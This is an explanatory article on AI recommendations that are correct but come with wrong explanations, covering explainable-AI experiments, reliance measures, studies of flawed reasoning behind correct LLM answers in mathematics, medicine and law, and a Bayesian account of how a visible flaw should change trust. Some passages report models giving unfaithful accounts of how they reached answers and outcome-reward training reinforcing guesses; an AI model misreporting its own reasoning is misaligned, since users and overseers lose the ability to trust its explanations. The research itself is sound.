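# AI recommendations that are right for the wrong reason, and what it costs people to reject or recheck them

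## Correct recommendations with wrong explanations

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that advises a person on a decision recommends an answer and often gives an explanation to support it, such as a written rationale, highlighted words or image regions, or a few similar examples. The person then makes the final decision. Researchers call this AI-advised decision making, and examples include a doctor reading a scan with the help of software and a volunteer identifying birds with an app. The recommendation and the explanation can be wrong independently, so a system can give the correct answer and a bad reason for it.

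In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (XAI is short for explainable AI), Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2024) used a model that names the bird species in a photograph and generates a sentence about the bird's features. The model correctly identified one bird as a Cerulean Warbler, but the accompanying sentence mentioned a grey head, which Cerulean Warblers do not have. Adult males have blue and white upperparts, and females are bluish-green. A birder who knows this can tell that the explanation is false, but cannot conclude from that alone that the name is wrong.

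Morrison and colleagues designed an experiment on how people react to AI recommendations that are right for the wrong reason. It used the four combinations of a right or wrong answer with a right or wrong explanation.

| | Explanation right | Explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation correct** | The AI names a Magnolia Warbler and describes the yellow belly, striped breast and grey head that the species has | The AI names a Cerulean Warbler and describes a grey head that the species lacks |
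| **Recommendation incorrect** | The AI names the wrong species, and its description fits the species it names | The AI wrongly names a Yellow-billed Cuckoo and describes a black wing that the species lacks |

A recommendation in the top right cell is right for the wrong reason. The lower left cell contains wrong recommendations with correct explanations, which are possible because Morrison and colleagues count an explanation as correct if it fits the species that the AI named, whatever bird is in the picture. Shown a Tennessee Warbler, the model answered "Orange-crowned Warbler" and offered three similar photographs in support, all of Tennessee Warblers. Under this rule, the explanation is incorrect because it does not support the recommendation, although a reader who followed the pictures and ignored the name would have identified the bird correctly.

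Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, explain why the top right cell is a problem. They ask why explanations so seldom help people make better decisions with AI advice. One hope was that explanations would expose the AI's mistakes. If a model that diagnoses lung cancer highlights an artifact outside the lung as the basis for its diagnosis, a doctor has some reason to distrust it. Fok and Weld think explanations usually fail to expose mistakes, and one of the two causes they give is that the AI can be "right for the wrong reason".

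They argue that a person who notices that the explanation is wrong may conclude that the answer is wrong too, and so reject a correct answer. A more careful person will remember that a bad argument can have a true conclusion, but nothing on the screen supports the answer. She has to solve the problem from scratch, so the AI has saved her no time.

Fok and Weld believe this but ran no experiment to test it. It applies only to people who notice the flaw and care about it. Someone who overlooks or disregards the grey head accepts "Cerulean Warbler" and is right. The second step also seems a little too strong. Even when the AI's explanation is wrong, its past record is some evidence that its answer is right. A birder with a candidate name can also check one page of the field guide instead of leafing through all the warblers, so "no time is saved" is better read as the limiting case.

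The other cause is "plausible but wrong", where an incorrect answer comes with a credible explanation. Fok and Weld illustrate it with a film review that begins by praising the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. The AI classifies the review as positive and highlights the praise. The highlighted words are in the review and favour a positive reading, so a person who looks only at them finds nothing to object to. Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues, in *Explanations considered harmful*, call it a "white-box paradox" when a plausible explanation leads someone to accept incorrect advice, and an "XAI halo effect" when a bad explanation leads someone to discard correct advice. Both mistakes arise because the quality of an explanation does not always match the correctness of the answer, so people cannot safely judge an answer by its explanation.

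### Three faults in an explanation

An explanation can be wrong because it contains a false statement, gives a reason that does not support the answer, or misdescribes how the system reached the answer. Readers can spot some of these faults more easily than others.

The statement about the grey head is false, and so is the explanation in one of the logic puzzles that Cabitza and colleagues gave to students. The students had to discard the word that did not belong. The simulated AI correctly discarded "flowers", but explained that the remaining words were names of colours, when they were names of flowers. Anyone with the relevant knowledge can see this kind of error. An ordinary vocabulary is enough for the puzzle, but judging the bird explanations takes more knowledge. Morrison's team checked the model's sentences against the Cornell Lab of Ornithology's guide, had several researchers classify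 them separately, and dropped the cases on which they could not agree. A beginner without the guide would probably not notice the errors.

An explanation can also fail to support the answer without containing anything false. In the bird experiment, the model correctly identified a photograph as a Nashville Warbler, but it retrieved the three most similar pictures from its training data, which showed a Painted Bunting, a Yellow-breasted Chat and an American Redstart. The photographs are genuine, but none is a reason to answer "Nashville Warbler". Whether a reader can see this depends partly on the interface. Captions would have made the fault obvious to everyone, but Morrison and colleagues did not label the pictures, so their participants had to recognise the three birds, or at least see that they were not all the same species.

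An explanation is unfaithful if it does not describe how the system reached its answer. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by the researcher Camburu that separates the accuracy of this description from whether the explanation is a sound argument for the answer. An explanation can therefore be true, support a correct answer, and still be unfaithful.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines how the company's language model, Claude, adds 36 and 59. One path in the model's internal computation produced a rough estimate of the sum while a parallel path worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got 95, Claude describes the method taught in school, carrying the 1, which justifies the answer but isn't how the model computed it.

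Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, meaning whether it reflects how the model reached its answer, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. People instead judge plausibility, which is how convincing they find the explanation. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested a related ability by asking people which steps in a model's written reasoning had influenced later steps. They compared the answers with measurements of what happened when the steps were changed. Participants were correct 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On questions where participants largely agreed, the majority answer was correct 42% of the time.

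Specialists have better tools, but they cannot directly observe a model's decision process either. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers therefore assess faithfulness through proxies, which rest on different assumptions. Anthropic's tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation, and as of 2025 it took a few hours of human effort on prompts of a few dozen words. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that anyone will ever find a strictly faithful explanation, because every explanation simplifies, and they would prefer to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree.

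Unfaithfulness alone therefore does not create Fok and Weld's dilemma. A person rejects or rechecks an answer because she can see a false statement or a reason that does not support the answer. In this literature, the "wrong reason" is the one displayed, whereas in ordinary speech it is the one someone really acted on. Claude's account of its addition is unfaithful, but 95 is not "right for the wrong reason" in this sense, because the displayed reason is fine. The lung scan may be the reverse case, because if the model did rely on the artifact, the highlighting is a faithful record of a bad reason.

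An unfaithful explanation can even help. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is incorrect. The highlights have nothing to do with how the system works, yet people who trust the answers with highlighted words will make better decisions. Fok and Weld likewise hold that for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than whether the explanation lets the person verify the answer.

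### Reliance and how to grade it

People under-rely on AI when they reject a correct recommendation, like the birder who rejects "Cerulean Warbler" after seeing the grey head. They over-rely on it when they accept an incorrect one, like the person who trusts the highlighted praise in the film review.

Researchers who pair a person with an AI hope for complementary performance, which Bansal, Wu and colleagues define in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* as accuracy above what either achieves alone. Fok and Weld also count decisions that take less effort as better performance, which matters when a correct recommendation comes with a wrong explanation. A birder who then identifies the warbler again herself loses no accuracy, but she does as much work as she would have done alone.

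To distinguish adopting an AI's advice from merely agreeing with it, experimenters ask for a person's own answer first, then show the AI's and allow a change. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which used this kind of procedure. Among cases where the person and the AI initially disagree, the hit rate is the share of correct recommendations the person adopts, and the false alarm rate is the share of incorrect recommendations the person adopts. If someone initially disagrees with ten correct and ten incorrect recommendations, then adopts six of the correct ones and three of the incorrect ones, her hit rate is 60% and her false alarm rate is 30%.

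All these measures judge the person by whether the recommendation turned out to be correct. Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance. They object that the grade is available only after the event, so consulting the best doctor in the world would count as inappropriate if the treatment happened to fail. They also object that it can grade identical choices differently. For example, two people with the same details apply for a loan, and the AI predicts that neither will default. One repays and the other defaults. A lender who followed the AI both times counts as having relied on it appropriately once and over-relied once, although she had no way to tell the applicants apart.

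They prefer strategy-graded reliance, under which a person should accept a recommendation when she can expect the AI to do better than she would, and reject it otherwise. Their example is a person who has been right 60% of the time on a task where the AI is right 99.999% of the time. She is unsure about a case and accepts the AI's answer, which turns out to be wrong. She over-relied if judged by the outcome, but under the strategy she was right to accept the answer, because the AI errs in about one of every 100,000 cases and she would err in about 40,000.

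The same example shows that good reliance does not guarantee complementary performance. If she defers every time, the team's score is the same as the AI's. She can beat the AI only if she knows something about the particular case, as experienced photographers do when they override a camera's automatic exposure in snow.

A perfect outcome grade is also a poor measure of performance. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 classes. Working alone, Avery is 80% accurate and Blake is 50% accurate. Their AI is only 10% accurate, but its explanations always let them tell when it is correct. Each accepts the AI's correct answers and classifies the remaining images unaided. Avery's accuracy with the AI is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%, and Blake's is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%, yet both have near-perfect outcome grades.

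Outcome grading is nonetheless the usual practice. Of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten scored final decisions against the correct answer and ten used the variant that takes the person's first answer into account. Neither approach records whether the explanation was right, which Morrison and colleagues added. Without that record, researchers can't distinguish people who reject good advice out of stubbornness from people who reject it because its explanation is wrong.

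*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) offers one way to distinguish such cases. It defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI, and it separates the loss caused by following the AI too often or too rarely from the loss caused by failing to distinguish one kind of case from another. The benchmark is the payoff a rational decision-maker could expect with the same information. This is similar to the strategy grade.

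Fok and Weld's account of "right for the wrong reason" fits poorly with their preference for grading by strategy. When they write that the person may "incorrectly" reject a correct answer, they are grading by outcome. By the strategy grade, the birder was wrong to reject "Cerulean Warbler" only if, after reading about the grey head, she could still expect the model to do better than she would. If the model usually gets the name right even when it gets the description wrong, and she is not much of an expert, she should have accepted. If a wrong description usually comes with a wrong name, rejecting the answer was sensible even though the name was right.

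## How a correct answer comes with a wrong explanation, and how often

Many AI systems produce the answer with one algorithm and the explanation with another, so an error in the explanation does not change the answer. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from credit scoring, where a model assesses an applicant and a second algorithm estimates which facts about the applicant drove the result. In one example, the explanation cites "employment stability", which the model never used. In another, SHAP, a popular method for estimating how much each feature contributed to a prediction, gives two different sets of important features when it is run twice on the same case with different random seeds. Suppose an explanation says that an applicant will repay because her employment is stable. A loan officer who knows that she has had four jobs in a year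 will see that this reason is false, but she may still repay.

The explanation may also be wrong because the model relied on the wrong feature. A classifier learns whatever predicts the right label in its training data, including features that only accompany the one that matters. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) compares this to a medical student who has memorised that elderly patients with sudden confusion usually have delirium. The rule helps her answer many multiple-choice questions correctly, but when the answer depends on a subtle ECG finding, her reasoning is wrong even if her answer is right. The lung cancer model would be in the same position if the artifact it highlights appeared mostly on scans of people with cancer. Its diagnoses would stay correct as long as the artifact and the disease occurred together.

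A language model that chooses among options can be right without having worked out the answer. Suppose a few stated facts place an apple in the garden, and the question is whether it is in the bathroom. A model that wrongly traces the apple to the kitchen still answers "false", which is correct. Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?*, gave five models deduction puzzles of this kind in late 2024 and checked the reasoning by hand. When "false" was the correct answer, GPT-4o chose it 97% of the time but reasoned correctly only 68% of the time. Gemma, a small Google model, chose correctly on 99% of the puzzles whose answer was "true" and 19% of those whose answer was "false", so it seems to have answered "true" almost regardless of the question. Its reasoning was correct on 31% of the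 "true" puzzles and 3% of the "false" ones.

Errors can also cancel. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of a model that has to find 15% of 80. It multiplies 80 by 0.2 instead of 0.15, then reports the product as 12, which is the correct answer even though 80 × 0.2 is 16.

Other errors do not affect the answer. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, often make a mistake and then correct it. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, used language models to split 1,260 samples of this working into steps and record which earlier steps each step drew on. In the reasoning models, most of the wrong steps were not used to derive the final answer. These models checked a recent step about 19 times per problem and the final answer about six times. Whether a correct answer comes with a wrong explanation therefore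 depends partly on how much of the working the interface displays. Someone who reads all of it will find false statements that may not appear in the finished solution.

Finally, a model may settle on an answer first and write the reasons afterwards. Song and colleagues noticed that models tended to pick "true" or "false" before solving the problem. A model can also start from an answer it remembers. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, found in early experiments that models had memorised court cases, especially much-discussed ones. A model that remembers a ruling can predict it correctly and then give reasons that have little to do with the court's.

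Giving a model the correct answer does not seem to improve its reasoning for that answer. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared four smaller models, including GPT-5.4-nano, with and without the correct answer in the prompt. Including the answer made no significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons on a test of finding faulty steps in a solution. When the models wrote their own reasoning, quality scores rose for all four models on only one of four question sets. Ling and colleagues conclude that the flaws lie in the structure of the reasoning rather than in uncertainty about the answer. That goes somewhat beyond their evidence, because the first test measures how well a model finds errors, and the second scores qualities like informativeness and grammar more than logic.

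### How often correct answers have flawed reasoning

Most of the figures come from small models or from models more than a year old. The most careful count, in *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), used solutions to olympiad-type mathematics problems from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two openly available reasoning models from early 2025. The models answered correctly on 117 of the 146 problems that required a specific answer. Graduate students in mathematics with competition experience judged the reasoning using the official solutions, and different graders reviewed each judgement in three rounds. They found the reasoning sound for 58 of the 117 correct answers, or 49.6%.

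The share varied with the difficulty of the problems. It was 54% for problems from the preliminary round of the Chinese olympiad and 58% for problems from OpenMathReasoning, a public collection. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the models gave 13 correct answers out of 31, and none of the 13 had sound reasoning. Across all the flawed solutions, the graders classed 60% as logical fallacies and 34% as guesses, such as trying a few examples and assuming that the pattern continues. (In their introduction, Guo and colleagues give 57.7% as the share of OpenMathReasoning solutions with flaws. In their results it is the share of correct answers with sound reasoning, which is what their counts support.)

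Under the graders' strict rule, a solution was sound only if every step followed from the problem and the steps before it. The solutions averaged about five steps. If errors occurred independently at each step, a model whose steps were sound 87% of the time would produce a fully sound five-step solution about half the time (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50). A rate of 49.6% is therefore compatible with most steps being sound. It is also weak evidence of how many flaws an ordinary reader would notice.

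Advani's study is much larger but harder to interpret. It covers 10,734 reasoning traces, meaning the written steps that lead to an answer, from Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. These models have 7 to 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and can run on consumer hardware. They answered school arithmetic problems, science questions and questions that require combining several facts. Other language models then scored each step as correct (1), partly flawed (0.5) or wrong (0). For a trace of *n* steps with scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the Reasoning Integrity Score is the average:

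(*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n*

Advani counts a trace as flawed if this average is below 0.8. By that standard, 50% of Mistral's correct answers had flawed reasoning, as did 55% of Llama's and 69% of Qwen's. Across models and tasks, the rate ranged from 44% for Mistral on arithmetic to 84% for Qwen on the questions that combine facts.

Advani tried cut-offs from 0.7 to 0.9 and chose 0.8 as the best balance between catching flawed traces and raising false alarms, but does not report the rates at the other cut-offs. They could be very different. Suppose that a trace has one wrong step and all the others are correct:

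| Steps in the trace | Score | Flawed at a cut-off of 0.7? | Flawed at 0.8? | Flawed at 0.9? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.75 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0.80 | No | No | Yes |
| 10 | 0.90 | No | No | No |

School arithmetic takes only a few steps, so many traces probably fall in the range where the cut-off decides the verdict. The average also gives every step the same weight, so a ten-step trace passes even if the answer depends on its one wrong step, while a four-step trace fails because of a mistaken aside. Advani calls the reasoning below the cut-off "fundamentally flawed", which is too strong for some of it.

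Advani also gives conflicting accounts of how the scores were obtained. The main text describes three judge models and the three-point scale. The supplementary material names different judges and has them answer yes or no to whether the context fully supports the step. A partly flawed step would earn 0.5 on the three-point scale but presumably 0 on the yes-or-no question, so yes-or-no scoring would push more traces below the cut-off.

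Advani also tested three remedies. When the models received relevant background text with the question, their reasoning scores rose by 0.23 to 0.93 standard deviations on arithmetic and on the questions that combine facts, but hardly changed on science. These gains are a best case, because the models received exactly the right material, which for arithmetic was a breakdown of the correct solution. Prompting the models to critique their own reasoning, or to verify each step, lowered the scores in 78% of comparisons, by about 0.15 standard deviations on average. Advani's explanation is that models of this size generate text that looks like reflection without reflecting, and add new errors in the process.

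The figures from Song and colleagues imply a minimum rate for a larger model, GPT-4o. On deduction puzzles whose answer was "false", it chose correctly in 97.0% of cases and reasoned correctly in 68.3%. Even if every case of correct reasoning ended in a correct choice, the other 28.7 percentage points, or about 30% of its correct choices, came with flawed reasoning. On arithmetic problems in the same format, it chose correctly in 97.3% of cases and reasoned correctly in 94.0%, so the minimum is only about 3%. Because the rate can differ so much between tasks, even for the same model, no single percentage describes how often AI is right for the wrong reason.

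Newer models solve many problems that these models could not, but that doesn't show how often their correct answers have flawed reasoning. The olympiad results suggest that unsound solutions are most common on problems near the limit of a model's ability. If so, a stronger model would reason soundly on the problems that used to be hard but still produce unsound solutions to harder ones.

### Medicine and law

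Bolla and colleagues gave 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam to six models, most of them small or older, such as GPT-4o-mini. Each model answered and listed clinical concepts as the basis for its answer. The researchers then deleted one concept at a time from the question and asked again. They counted a concept as a real influence if deleting it changed the answer, and only 23.3% of the concepts met this test. The share was lower for correct answers (21%) than for incorrect ones (40%).

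The test measures whether an explanation is faithful, not whether it is true or supports the answer, so despite the paper's title, this is not the rate at which correct medical answers come with wrong explanations. The test is a crude measure even of faithfulness. If a patient has three clear signs of a disease, deleting any one of them leaves the diagnosis unchanged, although all three are good reasons for it. This could also explain the difference between correct and incorrect answers, because easy questions often have redundant evidence, whereas an uncertain answer may change after almost any edit.

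Bolla and colleagues also report that pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited, which they take as a warning against trusting agreement between models. But the overlap was about as small, between 3% and 14%, when one model answered the same question repeatedly. The 8.8% may therefore have more to do with how much a model's cited concepts vary from one answer to the next than with disagreement between models about the reasons.

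In law, Raina and colleagues tested a more recent model, GPT-5.4, on 22 freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The model read the facts, wrote a legal assessment and predicted whether the court had found a violation. It was right in 77% to 82% of cases, depending on the prompt, but always answering "violation" would have been right in 77%. Three law students compared its assessments with the court's and rated their comprehensiveness on a five-point scale. Assessments with correct predictions averaged 4.27, and those with incorrect predictions averaged 4.20. The correlation between the quality of the reasoning and the correctness of the prediction was 0.08.

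In one of these cases, about photocopies and printouts sent to prisoners in Turkey, GPT-5.4 wrote that the facts "strongly" supported finding the interference unlawful. It then moved on to the next legal test, although unlawfulness alone would have been enough for a violation. The court had accepted that the interference had a legal basis, partly because the parties did not dispute this, a fact the model was not given.

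Raina and colleagues do not report how many correct predictions had wrong reasons. The near-zero correlation is weak evidence that reasoning and correctness are unrelated, because there were few cases and the ratings varied little, with most near the top of the scale.

A legal explanation can be wrong even when its sources are real. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of an answer that cites a real US rule of appellate procedure for a 30-day limit but states the limit too broadly. A reader who checks only that the rule exists and is on the right topic will miss the error. Legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering still make such mistakes, but less often.

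All these rates depend on who judges the reasoning. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) includes two examiners' comments on a Thai bar exam answer that reached the right conclusion without naming section 1023/1 of the law. One examiner objected that the reasoning omitted the decisive provision. The other thought the provision was implicit and the reasoning supported the conclusion. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) compares human and automated raters in eleven languages and finds that they agree on whether an answer is correct but not on what went wrong in the reasoning. However, its human reviewers judged the reasoning only where the answer was incorrect.

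Using language models as judges does not solve this. The three models that Raina and colleagues tried agreed with one another more than the law students did on how comprehensive the reasoning was, but their ratings correlated only weakly with the students' average (0.16 to 0.33). Advani's judge models also agreed with one another fairly well, but given this result, their agreement does not guarantee that human graders would have reached the same rates.

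### Why answer-only scoring misses the problem

Most benchmarks compare a model's final answer with a reference answer. A program can do this instantly, whereas Song and colleagues had to train students to read the reasoning. That extra work is a good reason to score only the answer, but the score is then the same whether the model solved the problem, guessed or made two errors that cancelled. For questions without answer options, Song and colleagues themselves counted the reasoning as correct whenever the final answer was, so the model that multiplied 80 by 0.2 and got 12 would have received full marks for reasoning.

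Even research on reasoning errors can leave out correct answers that come with wrong explanations. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) examines how models go wrong when they predict what a computer program will do. The study includes only traces that ended in a wrong output or failed to recognise an invalid input, assuming that errors in the output reflect flaws in the reasoning. That assumption may well be true, but it gives no information about flawed reasoning that ends in the right output.

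Some benchmarks grade the reasons as well as the answer. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for German law, gives up to 40 of its 100 points for the correct result, 50 for identifying the relevant law and applying it to the facts, and 10 for clarity. A model that guesses the right yes-or-no answer but gives worthless reasons loses at least half the points, while it would get full marks on a benchmark that grades only the answer.

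Training can also reward bad reasoning when the final answer is correct. In reinforcement learning with outcome rewards, a model writes many solutions, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the solutions with correct answers more likely. Suppose the answer to an olympiad problem is 7. One solution contains a proof, another contains a guess of 7 based on four examples, and a third contains a sound argument until an error in the last line gives 8. The proof and the guess receive the same reward, so training reinforces both, while the nearly correct argument receives none.

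Guo and colleagues think that rewarding only the final answer is why half of the correct answers in their study had unsound reasoning, and Ling and colleagues also warn that such rewards can favour invalid steps. The explanation is plausible, but the olympiad study cannot confirm it, because both of its models learned from outcome rewards and neither was compared with a model rewarded for sound steps. Guo and colleagues also worry that the problem may spread, because developers train new models on solutions that older models wrote. If developers keep every solution with a correct final answer, the training data will include lucky guesses.

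## What a wrong explanation says about the answer

If a birder notices that the grey head is wrong and infers that the name must be wrong too, she commits the argument from fallacy, also called the fallacy fallacy. This is the mistake of treating a bad argument for a conclusion as proof that the conclusion is false. Suppose someone argues that Ginger must be a cat because all cats are animals and Ginger is an animal. The argument fails because its premises would also be true of a dog called Ginger, but Ginger may still be a cat.

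The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a related mistake called quibbling, which is thinking that a minor fault undermines the main point. Its example is a critic who finds typos in a poem and concludes that it is uninspired. It is an easy mistake to make when an explanation is long. Lee and colleagues traced the wrong steps in the working of reasoning models and found that 79.6% had no connection to the final answer, 6.0% contributed to a correct answer, and 14.4% led to an incorrect one.

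### Removing support and showing falsehood

In *Defeasible Reasoning*, John Pollock uses the term "defeater" for new information that requires people to give up a belief they reasonably held, and he distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the conclusion is false. If someone has seen only white swans and concludes that all swans are white, a black swan rebuts that conclusion. An undercutting defeater removes the support for a conclusion without giving any reason to think it false. In Pollock's example, an ornithologist called Herbert says that not all swans are white, and then Simon, who is reliable, says that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's statement removes the reason to believe Herbert, who may still be right by accident.

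The grey head could be either kind of defeater, and the birder can find out which by looking at the photograph again. If the bird has no grey head, the AI has misdescribed it, and she has lost the reason she was given for the name. If the bird does have a grey head, it cannot be a Cerulean Warbler, and the AI's explanation contains evidence against its answer.

Pollock holds that a conclusion is justified as long as at least one undefeated argument supports it. Two arguments usually support an AI's answer, one from its explanation and one from its record. Pollock calls the second kind a statistical syllogism. For example, if an AI is usually right about birds, it is probably right about this one. If the explanation is wrong, the record still supports the answer, unless the AI is less accurate than usual when its explanations are flawed.

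The birder may also have an opinion that conflicts with the AI's. Pollock describes a similar case where Jones comes into a windowless room and says that it is raining, then Smith comes in and says that it is not. Pollock thinks that if both are reliable and we have nothing else to go on, we should believe neither. But a person who has to make a decision cannot always withhold judgement, and she and the AI are rarely equally reliable, so she needs to know how likely each of them is to be right.

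### The illegal path

Fok and Weld use a maze to illustrate the limits of a flawed explanation. The AI says there is a path from the entrance to the exit and draws one as its explanation. If a person traces the drawn path and finds that it never crosses a wall, the answer must be right, and checking it this way takes far less work than searching the maze. If the path does cross a wall, the answer could still be right, because another path may exist. To rule that out, the person would have to search the maze themselves.

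Fok and Weld compare this to the computer science problem of deciding whether the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two connected points match. A colouring that works proves that the answer is yes, but a mistake in one colouring does not prove that the answer is no, because another colouring might work. In both problems, a good explanation proves the answer but a bad one does not disprove it, which they call one-sided verifiability.

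Still, an illegal path may be evidence that the answer is wrong. If the AI nearly always draws a legal path when there is one, a line through a wall suggests that it could not find one. A flaw therefore counts against an answer if flaws are more common with incorrect answers than with correct ones.

### How much a flaw should lower confidence

Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, and its explanations have a visible flaw in 20% of cases when its answer is correct and 60% when it is incorrect. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 900 are correct, 180 of them with flawed explanations, and 100 are incorrect, 60 of them with flawed explanations. So 180 of the 240 flawed explanations, or 75%, come with a correct answer. If the AI is right 80% of the time and the flaw rates stay the same, the figure falls to 57%.

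| Out of 1,000 recommendations | Correct | Incorrect | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right 90% of the time, visible flaw | 180 | 60 | 75% |
| AI right 90% of the time, no visible flaw | 720 | 40 | 95% |
| AI right 80% of the time, visible flaw | 160 | 120 | 57% |
| AI right 80% of the time, no visible flaw | 640 | 80 | 89% |

A person who would be right 70% of the time on her own should keep the first AI's answer after seeing a flaw, because that answer is still 75% likely to be right. She should replace the second AI's answer with her own, because it is only 57% likely to be right. The flaw is equally strong evidence in both cases, but it changes her decision only in the second.

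The calculation is an application of Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence. If *a* is the AI's accuracy, *c* the share of correct answers with a visible flaw, and *w* the share of incorrect answers with one, then

P(correct | flaw) = *ac* / (*ac* + (1 − *a*)*w*)

It is easier to see what matters if we use odds, meaning the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. The person should keep the answer if

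*a*/(1 − *a*) × *c*/*w* > *h*/(1 − *h*)

where *h* is her own accuracy. In the example, flaws are three times as common in incorrect answers, so a flaw divides the odds by three. The first AI's odds fall from 9 to 3, and the second AI's from 4 to about 1.3. Her own odds are 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. For someone with her accuracy and these flaw rates, the break-even point is an AI that is right 87.5% of the time.

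This rule is strategy-graded reliance applied to cases with a visible flaw. So *h* should be her accuracy in those cases, which may be lower than her usual accuracy if flaws tend to appear on hard problems. The rule also assumes that her mistakes and the AI's are equally harmful. A doctor who thinks the AI's errors are more dangerous than her own should demand better odds that the AI is right before she keeps its answer.

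If she has worked out her own answer and it differs from the AI's, the disagreement is further evidence that the AI is wrong. Suppose there are only two possible answers and, among the flawed cases, her errors are independent of the AI's. The first AI is right and she is wrong in 0.75 × 0.3 = 22.5% of these cases, and the reverse happens in 0.25 × 0.7 = 17.5%. When they disagree, the AI's answer is therefore correct only about 56% of the time, but it is still the better choice. As before, keeping the AI's answer is better whenever the AI is more accurate than she is in these cases.

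### Estimates from real models

The flaw rates in the example are invented, and real ones vary widely. In *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, Ye and Durrett (2022) had InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, answer questions by combining facts from several paragraphs, some of them included to mislead it. The model wrote an explanation before each answer. The paper's percentages imply that 51 of the 250 explanations contained a false statement and only three of those 51 came with a correct answer.

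In this task, the model's answer could hardly be right if the statement before it was false, so checking the statement also checked the answer. For example, when asked how many chapters a manga artist's most famous work has, the model took the number 64 from a sentence about something else, stated that the work has 64 chapters, and then answered 64.

The olympiad solutions that Guo and colleagues graded were very different. The graders judged 88 of the 146 solutions unsound, but 59 of those 88 (67%) had the correct answer. The table shows how this share varied with the source of the problems. I calculated its last three columns from the percentages and counts that the two papers report.

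| Task | Accuracy | Correct answers with a flaw | Incorrect answers with a flaw | Chance of a correct answer after a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about several paragraphs (Ye and Durrett) | 62% | 2% | 51% | 6% |
| OpenMathReasoning (Guo and colleagues) | 93% | 42% | 100% | 85% |
| Chinese olympiad, preliminary round (Guo and colleagues) | 88% | 46% | 100% | 77% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad (Guo and colleagues) | 42% | 100% | 100% | 42% |

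On the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, every solution was unsound, so finding a flaw left the chance that the answer was correct unchanged at 42%. On the other two sets, a flaw lowered that chance only slightly, because the models were so accurate to begin with. No incorrect answer had sound reasoning, as expected, because if every step follows from the problem, the answer does too.

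These graders were looking for any unsound step. By that standard, a single flaw in a long explanation can be almost useless as evidence about the answer. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) used a language model to judge the individual steps in medical explanations written by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, before and after they trained it to imitate a stronger one. In the explanations written before training, 22% of the steps were wrong on the 784 exam questions that the model answered correctly both before and after training, compared with 31% across all 1,273 questions. If the number of steps per question was similar throughout, about 44% of steps were wrong on the remaining questions, which include all those that the original model got wrong.

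An explanation had about nine steps. If errors occurred independently, 89% of the explanations in the first group would contain at least one error, compared with 99% in the second. A reader who stops after finding one error has learned very little about whether the answer is right. The number of errors is more useful. Under the same assumption, explanations with exactly one error are seven times as common in the first group as in the second. Those with three errors are about equally common in both groups, and those with four are three times as common in the second. So a reader who finds one mistake, then checks the other eight steps and finds them right, has some reason to trust the answer. Real errors probably cluster, which would change these numbers.

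A reader's experience with a model can also go out of date when the model changes. The training raised the model's accuracy from 73% to 76% when it answered each question once, and from 75% to 84% when it gave 64 answers and the most frequent one counted. But on questions the model got right both before and after training, the share of wrong steps rose from 22% to 38%. A doctor who had learned to treat a false clinical statement as a warning would see more such warnings on correct answers after the training.

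### When a weak reason counts against a conclusion

People sometimes become less confident in a conclusion after hearing a weak argument for it, even if the argument contains no error. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2013), in *James is polite and punctual (and useless)*, explain this as an inference from what the argument leaves out. If a referee says only that James is punctual, the reader assumes the referee had nothing better to say.

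The inference makes sense only if the source would have given a better reason if one existed. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, tested this with a game about five hidden sticks, each between one and nine inches long. The participant judged whether their average length was more or less than five inches. A contestant who could see all five, and who would win if the participant said "more", chose one stick to reveal.

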